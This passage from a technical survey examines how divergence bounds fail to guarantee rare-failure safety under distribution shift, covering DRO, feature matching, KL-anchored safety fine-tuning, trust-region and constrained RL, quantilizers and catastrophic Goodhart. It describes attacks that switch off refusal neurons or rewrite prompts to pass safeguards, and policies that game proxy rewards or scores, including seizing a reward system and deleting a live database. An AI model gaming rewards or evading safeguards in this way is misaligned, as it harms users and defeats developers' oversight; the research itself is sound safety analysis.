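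During training, the method repeatedly divides a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a much larger "deployment" set. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the fit set and trains the model to reduce

sum over ranks j of w_j × (forecast score_j − actual score_j)²,

where rank 1 is the highest score in the deployment set, and the weights w_j set how much each deployment size counts. The sum includes only ranks beyond the range of the fit set.

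A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous on ordinary tasks, so that its worst failures are no longer surprising. In one run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score, and it penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

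The main language-model experiment was a game in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by less than a factor of six. The method and direct training against leaks both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

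The advantage was smaller in a grid of squares where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training on reward. After a correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training.

The score covered only the first token, so a model might also lower it without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. To check this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

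On the toxic prompts, the first training runs ruined the models' replies. A gentler version of the training, designed to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible, kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

These results show that training can make a tail easier to forecast, but they don't solve the problem of unknown cues. The strong attacks were rare in each fit set, but the training data contained them, and the new passwords came with attacks of the same kind. A phrase that nobody thought to include would not affect the forecast or the training loss.

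### Small distances and large tail gaps

The forecast can also fail because deployment differs from testing, even when the difference looks negligible. The paper proves that the KL divergence can be tiny even when the gap between rare extremes is large, and the proof also covers the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, with N at a million and a gap of 10, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.00005. This distance measures how far probability moves on average, so moving a very small amount of it a long way barely changes the result.

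This result is consistent with the exact KL bound. The proof's construction makes every score above a certain threshold about 44,000 times as likely and every score below it slightly less likely. No other distribution in the KL ball makes exceeding that threshold more likely. The actual divergence is about 0.000019 nats, and the bound then allows a probability of exceeding the threshold of at most two in a million, which is exactly the probability that occurs. The proof is a problem for developers who take a small divergence as evidence that a forecast made under P will still hold under Q.

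A limit on how much more common extreme scores become in deployment would protect the forecast better. If scores above some level are at most ρ times as common in deployment as under P, a developer can account for the shift by forecasting for ρ times as many tasks from P. In the example, a forecast for a million deployment tasks would have to cover 44 billion tasks from P.

Alternatively, developers can include the shift in training. In the password game, the researchers drew the fit sets from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets from the others, which raised the original model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as training did without the shift. But this method required samples from the deployment distribution, and the experiment did not test a shift the developers had failed to anticipate.

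## What happens when supervised training minimises the bound?

Developers can lower the right-hand side of a bound during training in two ways. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the model's worst-case loss over the KL ball. Feature matching shrinks the distance term by making the model's internal features similar for training and deployment inputs. Researchers have tried both mainly on classifiers. More recently, researchers have fine-tuned language models under a KL penalty and cited the KL bound as evidence that the models stay safe.

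### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss under P. DRO instead minimises

the largest average loss under any Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the radius of the ball. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game. An adversary reweights the training examples to make the loss as large as the radius allows, and the learner then minimises the reweighted loss.

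The learner does not have to try every distribution in the ball. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives a ceiling for each t above 0, and the lowest of these ceilings is exact. For a loss ℓ(x), the worst case therefore equals

minimum over t of (ρ + ln Z(t)) / t, with Z(t) = average under P of exp(t × ℓ(x)).

This dual form of the problem replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of losses. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the search only needs to cover values of 1/t up to B/ρ.

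Differentiating the dual with respect to the model's weights gives the training update:

average under P of (exp(t × ℓ(x)) / Z(t)) × (gradient of ℓ(x)).

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, while DRO weights each example by the exponential of t times its loss. Classifiers are usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, −ln π, where π is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The weight is then proportional to 1/π^t. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 99% of examples and 0.01 on the rest. At t = 1, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5 nats, the hard 1% receives 48% of the total weight.

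But the adversary can only reweight examples that the developers have collected. If the coding assistant does no harm on any of them, the worst-case harm rate is zero at every radius, so training has nothing to reduce. Putting all the weight on one of N examples gives a KL divergence of ln N nats, or 13.8 nats for a million examples, so at any larger radius the worst-case loss is just the highest loss in the sample. Unlimited data would not help with situations outside the support of P, because no distribution in a KL ball around P gives them any weight.

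### Why the worst case often selects the same model

When every task is either harmful or harmless, the worst-case harm rate is the largest q that satisfies the coin formula given earlier. The model affects this rate only through p, and the rate rises with p until it reaches 100%. A model with the lowest p therefore also has the lowest worst-case harm rate.

Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergences, a family that includes KL and chi-squared. They point out that it also affects model selection, because developers who choose the training setting with the lowest worst-case error rate will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error rate. Once the worst case reaches 100%, the bound is less informative than p. At a KL divergence of 13.82 nats, the bound is 100% both for an assistant that fails on one task in a million and for one that fails on every task.

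A bound can still affect how cautious a developer makes a model. For example, the prediction ranges of Gui and colleagues must be wider when the ball is larger, even though their ranking stays the same.

The equivalence does not hold when the model's behaviour on a task is random and the KL ball covers only the distribution of tasks. With a KL radius of 1 nat, the assistant that always does harm on one task in a million has a worst-case harm rate of 9.5%. An assistant with a 5% chance of harm on every task has a worst-case rate of 5%, because changing the mix of tasks does not affect it. DRO would select the second assistant, although it does harm 50,000 times as often in training.

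Classifiers also train on smooth losses such as cross-entropy instead of on yes-or-no errors, so the proof does not cover the training. Hu and colleagues address this with two more theorems. If the data are unlimited and the model can represent any function, DRO with a standard classification loss has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. If the data are limited and the model outputs a single number, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training can settle if it uses a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors.

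For example, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. At t = 1, the exponential of this loss is 1 + e^−m, so DRO minimises the average of e^−m, known as the exponential loss. This older alternative to the logistic loss is known to be sensitive to outliers. A mislabelled example with a margin of −10 has about twice the gradient weight of a borderline example under the logistic loss, but 22,000 times the weight under the exponential loss.

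A mislabelled example and a rare, dangerous task can both have a high loss, and the exponential weight cannot distinguish them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

### Networks that fit every example

Large neural networks can often fit all their training data. If the loss on every example is near zero, the average loss is also near zero under any reweighting of those examples, including the worst one. The network's behaviour on new tasks then depends on which of the many well-fitting solutions training reaches.

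In a simple case, DRO and ordinary training produce the same model. Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples, its weights start at zero, and the training inputs are linearly independent. Each training step adds a combination of those inputs to the weights. DRO changes the proportions, but the weights remain a combination of the inputs, and only one such combination fits every example exactly. Both methods therefore end at that combination if they reach zero loss.

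*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of result to sufficiently wide networks. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training. The paper also shows that a small penalty on large weights (regularisation) does not help if the network still nearly fits its training data.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their networks fitted every group of training examples but did poorly on new examples from some groups. DRO became useful once they regularised much more strongly or stopped training early, which raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. This required knowing the groups and leaving some training error for DRO to redistribute.

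### When the worst case ranges over groups

Groups help because they limit how the adversary can reweight tasks. Suppose assistant A fails on 1% of Python tasks and 50% of COBOL tasks, while assistant B fails on 2% of both. If 1% of training tasks are in COBOL, A has the lower average failure rate, 1.49% against 2%. A also has the lower worst-case rate, 11.7% against 13.2%, when the adversary can reweight individual tasks within a KL ball of radius 0.144 nats. But if the adversary can change only the shares of the two languages, the same radius allows at most 10% COBOL. The worst case is then 5.9% for A and 2% for B, so DRO selects B.

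Hu and colleagues propose this form of DRO, in which users sort the training examples into groups and assume that only the groups' shares will change. With the chi-squared divergence and a small radius δ, the worst case equals

average error + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rates across groups).

Training on this quantity makes the error rates more even, which ordinary DRO has no particular reason to do.

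They compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5 nats. In eight comparisons the groups were the classes, and in four they were subcategories within classes. Each cell below gives the ordinary error rate, then the worst error rate when the groups' shares change.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | DRO over examples | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
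| Census records, by class | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Handwritten digits, by class | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |
| Letters, by subcategory | 17.5% / 52.1% | 28.0% / 60.1% | 34.2% / 43.0% |

DRO over examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons. By the theorem above, its worst-case error rate over the KL ball was also no better. It achieved the lowest worst-case value of the smooth loss it trained on, so the optimisation worked, but the improvement in loss did not carry over to the error rate.

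DRO over groups lowered the group worst case in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except satellite images grouped by class. The improvement usually came with more errors on the original mix of examples. For letters grouped by subcategory, the error rate on that mix nearly doubled.

The groups in these experiments matched the shift used for testing. A developer has to choose groups based on which shifts are likely, and Hu and colleagues suggest using the time and place of data collection when nothing better is available. As with the isotonic constraint, the guarantee no longer applies if harmful requests become more common within a group. A group with no failures in training also adds nothing to the worst case, even though it may be dangerous later.

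DRO over examples is easier to justify in regression, where the model predicts a quantity and developers train and test on the same loss. There, a steeper loss can make the model more robust to distribution shift, though Hu and colleagues warn that outliers still need to be removed from the data.

### Learning features that look alike

A developer who has unlabelled deployment inputs can try to reduce the distance itself. The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Take any two of the available models and compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. Let d be the largest such gap for any pair, and let λ be the lowest combined error that any single model achieves on the two distributions. Then

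deployment error ≤ training error + d + λ.

To prove the bound, let m* be the model that achieves λ. Another model m can err in deployment only where m* errs or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement under Q is at most d higher than under P, and under P they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the training error from labelled training examples and d from unlabelled inputs, provided the set of available models is not too rich. Domain-adversarial training reduces both terms. In the original algorithm, a network called the discriminator predicts where each input came from. The algorithm reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it to the feature network, which therefore learns features that make this prediction harder.

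The distance between features depends on the model's weights, as it must for training to minimise the bound. But the algorithm leaves out λ, which can't be observed and can rise because the best joint model now has to work from the features instead of the original inputs.

Features can always match if they carry no information. A network that maps every input to the same value makes d zero, though its training error will usually be high, so the method has to find features that match and still predict the training answers.

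By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between training and deployment is never larger for features than for the inputs they come from. It stays the same if the inputs can be recovered from the features, and falls only if the features discard information that helps tell training from deployment. Discarding that information may be harmless, for example if it identifies the scanner that took a medical image. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that inputs with many variables often contain such irrelevant details, but warns that success often depends on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

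### A perfect match with every answer wrong

In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, both visible terms vanish and every deployment answer is wrong.

Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. A model that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either setting, so λ = 0.

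If the feature network adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure. But the right answer for features above 0.5 is 1 in training and 0 in deployment, and below 0.5 it is the reverse. Any answer a model gives for a feature is therefore right in one setting and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A model with no training error is always wrong in deployment.

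The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 100%. It was vacuous from the start, because the original training and deployment inputs do not overlap. Two models can therefore agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input, which makes d equal to 100%. The feature network moved this 100% from d, which the developers can measure, to λ, which they cannot.

Without the feature network, a model that answers 1 on a single interval and makes no training errors gets at most half the deployment inputs wrong, so matching the features made the outcome worse.

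Another feature network would have solved the problem. It adds 1 to training inputs as before but replaces each deployment input x with 2 − x. The features match just as well, and matching features now have the same right answer in training and deployment. The training error and the distance are zero for both networks, so the training objective has the same value for both, even though the first is always wrong in deployment and the second is always right.

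The coding assistant could fail in this way when it deletes old tables. If training requests concern test databases and deployment requests concern live ones, the words "test" and "live" reveal which setting a request came from. Domain-adversarial training rewards features that hide this difference. Hiding it doesn't increase training error, because deletion is always right in training, but in deployment the assistant needs to know whether the database is live. The original requests involve only covariate shift, because no request has two right answers, but the training method creates concept drift by giving the same representation to requests that need different actions.

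Matching features also causes errors when the right answers become more or less common. Suppose the assistant should refuse 1% of requests in training and 10% in deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, it refuses equally often in both. Its error rates in training and deployment must then add up to at least 9%, because any single refusal rate differs from 1% and 10% by a total of at least 9 percentage points.

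Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their even mixture. This limit is looser here, at 1.6%, and they acknowledge that it is not always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimising training error are fundamentally flawed when the frequencies of the answers differ between domains.

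### Feature matching in experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits that contain the digits in different proportions. In all four experiments, accuracy on the deployment collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. A developer without labelled deployment examples could not have used training accuracy to decide when to stop.

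The decline fits their theorem but does not show that different digit frequencies caused it. The theorem limits the combined error and does not predict how accuracy changes during training. It also does not rule out a benefit from a small amount of matching, and the early rise in accuracy suggests there was one.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made a broader comparison. It introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets for testing methods that train on several domains and then face a new one. The methods tested included domain-adversarial training and DRO over groups. With careful implementation and tuning, ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods. DomainBed mainly tested image classifiers from that period, and it measured average accuracy instead of rare failures. Its result is evidence against expecting a general improvement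 from these methods, but it does not contradict the gains on known groups.

### Safety fine-tuning with a KL anchor

Several recent methods for language models use a KL penalty to keep some part of a model's behaviour close to a reference. Their guarantees often rely on Pinsker's inequality, as in *Shape it Up!*, but the divergence compares responses to the same prompts. The chain rule shows what such a penalty leaves out. The KL divergence between the new model's conversations in deployment and the reference model's conversations in training is

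KL(Q||P) + average over deployment prompts of KL(new answers||reference answers).

The penalty does not affect the first term, and it controls the second only on average over the prompts used for fine-tuning.

Suppose the reference model has a 0.1% chance of complying with a harmful prompt, and fine-tuning raises this to 100%. The divergence on that prompt is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the prompt makes up one in a million of the fine-tuning prompts, it adds about 0.000007 nats to the average divergence, which would barely change a penalty on that average. If users then share the prompt until it makes up 1% of deployment prompts, the model does harm at least 1% of the time.

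*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) studies models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. After 500 steps of this training, refusal rates on harmful prompts fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%. To prevent this, the researchers identified a "safety circuit" of the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which made up less than 2% of those they measured. They then penalised the KL divergence of these features from their original values on a set of reference prompts.

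By the theorem, if this penalty is at most ε, the average refusal rate over a set of harmful prompts changes by at most C × √ε, where C is a constant. The reference prompts must represent the harmful prompts, because a penalty that is small on one set of prompts may not be small on another. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average. The test set has 520 prompts, so fully reversing the model's behaviour on one of them changes the average by only 0.19 percentage points. If C were 1/√2, the constant in Pinsker's inequality, ε would have to be below about 0.000007 nats to rule out such a reversal.

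The proof also assumes that the refusal rate is approximately a function of the circuit alone. Liu, Fu and Ho describe this link between the circuit and safety as an experimental finding, not a premise of the theorem, but the proof uses it. When they switched off the circuit in a Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. The circuit therefore matters, but about half of the refusals survived without it, so features outside the circuit must also support refusal. The penalty does not prevent those features from changing.

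The evidence for prompts outside the reference set is experimental. The researchers found the circuit using 1,429 prompts from three collections and tested refusals on a fourth. After anchored training, a nine-billion-parameter model refused 98.5% of the test prompts, compared with 69.9% without the anchor, and kept almost all of its gain in capability. In a smaller model, the refusal rate was still 95.8% after 5,000 steps. These results are strong for one new collection of prompts, but they do not provide a limit for prompts chosen to defeat the anchored model.

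*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) defends against an attacker who has a model's weights and switches off the neurons responsible for refusals. During fine-tuning, the method switches off these neurons and trains the rest of the network to refuse. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers similar with and without the neurons. Both sets of answers come from the model being trained, so the penalty does not keep that model close to an earlier, trusted one.

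Their theorem assumes that this divergence averages at most η over a distribution of unsafe prompts, and that the attacker can exploit each remaining safety neuron independently with a fixed probability. If η is small enough, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is no higher than it would be without the defence. With 20 safety neurons, a 10% chance of exploiting each one, and a defence that covers half of them, the chance of exploiting at least one falls from 88% to 65%. The theorem then requires η to be at most 0.026 nats. Comparing upper limits does not show that the actual success rate is low.

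The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Gao and colleagues trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on another, using five attacks that rewrite prompts to get past a model's safeguards. In the main experiment, with three models, none of these attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time. A different attack, which switches off neurons, succeeded on 89% of requests against an undefended Llama model and 4% against the defended one. The researchers do not extend the theorem to other prompt distributions, and the limitations they list concern developers' access to the training process.

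A bound on the training data may also fail to describe the trained model. Lee and colleagues, whose THINKSAFE method trains a model on its own filtered answers, prove that filtering changes the average score on a harmless prompt by at most 1 − α, where α is the share of answers the filter accepts. If it accepts 98%, accuracy can change by at most two percentage points, while Pinsker's inequality would allow ten. But as Lee and colleagues point out, this limit applies to the filtered answers the model learns from, and imperfect fine-tuning adds further error. The limit also covers only harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the filter removes every answer it judges unsafe, yet the smallest model they trained still gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test, down from 68% before training.

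## What happens when a policy is trained under a KL limit?

In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect which situations it encounters next. A coding agent that learns to run the tests before editing a file will see more test results than before. Much of the distribution shift therefore comes from training itself.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In this section, P is the distribution of situations and actions that an old or trusted policy produces, and Q is the one the new policy produces. The distance between P and Q depends on the model's weights, so training can limit it directly. This limit does not cover changes in what customers ask for.

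### The bound behind trust regions

A developer who wants to improve a policy has data only from the current version. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error in using those data to estimate a new policy's performance.

A policy's return is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The number γ is the discount. The advantage of an action is how much it raises the return compared with following the old policy from the same situation. The new policy's return equals the old return plus the sum of the discounted advantages along the new policy's path. Computing this sum requires knowing which situations the new policy will meet, so Schulman and colleagues estimate it using the situations that the old policy met. They then prove that

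new return ≥ estimated return − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation),

where C = 4 × ε × γ / (1 − γ)² and ε is the size of the largest advantage.

One proof pairs the two policies so that they choose the same action at each step with probability at least 1 − α. The estimate accounts for the first disagreement, so only a second disagreement on the same path can make it wrong. The error therefore grows with α², which is at most the KL divergence. Longer horizons contain more pairs of steps at which the policies could disagree, which is why C has a squared term.

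This bound can serve as a training objective. Its distance term changes with the policy, and if the policy is unchanged, the right side equals the old return. Therefore, if a developer maximises the right side exactly, the return can never fall.

The difficulty is the size of the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times the largest advantage. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the estimated return can rise for a given divergence, and comparing this limit with the penalty shows that no update larger than about 0.000013 nats can be worthwhile. Schulman and colleagues note that such a penalty would make the steps very small.

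They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which was 0.01 nats in their experiments with simulated robots. This limit is almost 800 times the largest update the penalty would allow. At 0.01 nats, the penalty is 396 times the largest advantage, but no policy change can alter the return by more than 100 times the largest advantage. The bound is therefore vacuous for an update of that size.

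They also limited the average divergence over situations instead of the largest one, because a separate constraint for every situation is impractical. An average limit can allow a large change in a rare situation. If a situation makes up one in a million of those that occur under the old policy, an average limit of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of up to 10,000 nats there. The theory also assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm estimates them from samples.

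The practical algorithm therefore loses the guarantee that the return never falls. It still solved all the simulated movement tasks, including hopping and walking, while a similar method with a fixed penalty failed to make the hopper and the walker move forward. A version that limited the largest divergence was feasible only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned slightly more slowly. These results support the fixed limit as a way to keep training stable, but they measure average reward, not rare harm.

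The direction of the divergence also matters for rare harm. Schulman and colleagues limit KL(old||new), while the harm bound uses KL(new||old). Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL(new||old) of 0.082 nats but a KL(old||new) of only 0.01 nats. KL(old||new) stays finite even when the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

Each update also starts from the previous policy instead of the original one. Suppose the coding assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a live database in some situation, and each update may change its policy in that situation by up to 0.01 nats, measured as KL(new||old). The chance can reach 0.16% after one update, 1% after two and 50% after about a dozen.

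### Adding a safety constraint

Training can limit harm separately from reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give each harmful event a cost and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit d. They prove a tighter version of the trust-region bound, based on the average divergence, and apply it to both costs and rewards.

Their theory provides an update that never breaks the constraint. It adds a multiple of √KL to the estimated cost before comparing the total with d. When the discount is close to 1, this margin is so large that the updates might be tiny, so Achiam and colleagues drop it and use a fixed KL limit δ instead. The remaining guarantee is

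expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, from any state, caused by following the new policy for one step and then the old one. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a violation of up to about 1,400 times ε_C. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous unless ε_C is below about 0.07.

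The method did much better in simulation than this figure suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The method kept the cost close to its limit almost throughout training. A fixed penalty was hard to set. For the four-legged robot, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, and the policy trained with a coefficient of 5 earned no reward.

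To allow for approximation errors, they also added to the cost a learned estimate of the risk of entering an unsafe state. This helped in the experiments, but it depends on how well the learned model predicts that risk. The constraint itself covers only the average cost in the training environment, so an unsafe state that never occurs there adds nothing to that cost.

More recent methods still have limited guarantees. *CSPO* (2026) proves that its updates reduce a constraint violation whenever the violation exceeds a threshold. This result is local and holds only while certain quantities in the algorithm stay fixed.

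### Staying close to a base policy

Language-model training often measures the distance from a fixed base policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what people want. They then train the policy to maximise

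average proxy reward − β × KL(new policy||base policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. This policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. It is the exponential tilt from the derivation of the KL bound, with t = 1/β and the reward in place of the harm function. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from this tilted policy.

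If the proxy reward is highest for harmful answers, a well-trained policy becomes the worst case in the KL ball. Suppose deleting a live database clears an error message, so the proxy reward wrongly gives the deletion a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The base policy deletes the database once in a million answers. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy deletes it in 2.2% of answers, at a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats. At β = 0.067, it deletes it in 75%.

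The KL penalty gives some protection when the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, because no answer then becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely at the optimum. This cap on the density ratio is 7.4 at β = 0.5, which would be an excellent guarantee, but about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. The cap also applies only to the exact optimum, and a network that approximates the optimum well on average can exceed the cap on rare answers.

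A KL budget is therefore much better at limiting random errors than an optimiser. If a change to the policy raises and lowers probabilities without regard to harm, the expected harm rate stays at one in a million, whatever the KL divergence. An optimiser instead makes the changes that increase reward the most within the budget. Every policy known to be safe may be close to an unsafe one, because a small part of a policy's behaviour can make it dangerous. The blending proposal in *To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* has this weakness.

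A tighter KL limit also reduces how much the policy can gain. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality caps the increase in average reward at √(KL/2), so raising the average by 0.5 requires a KL of at least 0.5 nats. At 0.5 nats, the KL bound allows the probability of a catastrophe to rise from one in a million to 5.1%.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer caps the density ratio by construction. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction f in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the base policy. With f = 1%, the coding assistant's harm rate rises from one in a million to at most one in 10,000, even if every harmful action ranks first. The KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 nats, and a developer who knew only that figure would have to allow for a harm rate as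 high as 38%.

The quantilizer also gets the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same cap, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

Researchers have no agreed method for training a network to behave this way. A simple substitute is to sample n answers from the base policy and use the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the harm rate is at most n × p. But it takes n samples to produce each answer, and an agent cannot try a hundred versions of a task on a customer's live system and keep the best. Applying the cap at each step does not solve this, because density ratios multiply over steps.

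Training a network to imitate the selected answers would take less compute, but the cap would no longer be guaranteed, because the training loss is an average and hardly changes if the network makes one very rare answer far too likely. The guarantee also depends on the base policy's harm rate, which developers may be unable to measure.

### When the reward error has heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty can make up for errors in the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Their answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

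A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For such a reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, while the KL divergence is at most about

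(c/t) × ln(1 / (original probability of exceeding t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy that receives a reward above a million once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises the average reward by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

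If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy gains nothing useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true utility has a light tail, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models because each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

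The policy in this proof differs from the base policy in only one of every 100,000 answers. This is nearly harmless if those answers are just useless, but it is dangerous if they earn extreme reward through something like seizing control of the reward system, because that needs to succeed only once.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error and the utility are independent, both have light tails and the utility has no maximum, the average utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. The reason is visible in the tilted policy. Multiplying probabilities by exp(U/β) is the same as multiplying them by exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), so independence lets the policy favour high utility whatever the errors are. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is small enough.)

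The same division applies to quantilizers. Choosing answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold is quantilization, and raising the threshold lowers f. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the utility, then as the threshold rises, the average utility returns to what it was without selection.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its answers would diverge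 from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

That is reassuring about these two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Even with light-tailed errors, optimisation could still lower true utility, because the errors are probably not independent of utility. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers the true reward, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the dependence between errors and utility explains the discrepancy.

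They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only when utility is between −1 and 1. A very high proxy reward almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre answer, so selecting for high proxy reward brings the average utility back to zero.

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping point. Bounding also does not help in the database example, where the reward never exceeds 1.

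### A chi-squared guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence and obtain a bound on the true reward. They start from how designers choose a proxy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

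Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They measure the distance between policies by comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight.

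Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem then states that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so by the chi-squared inequality its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

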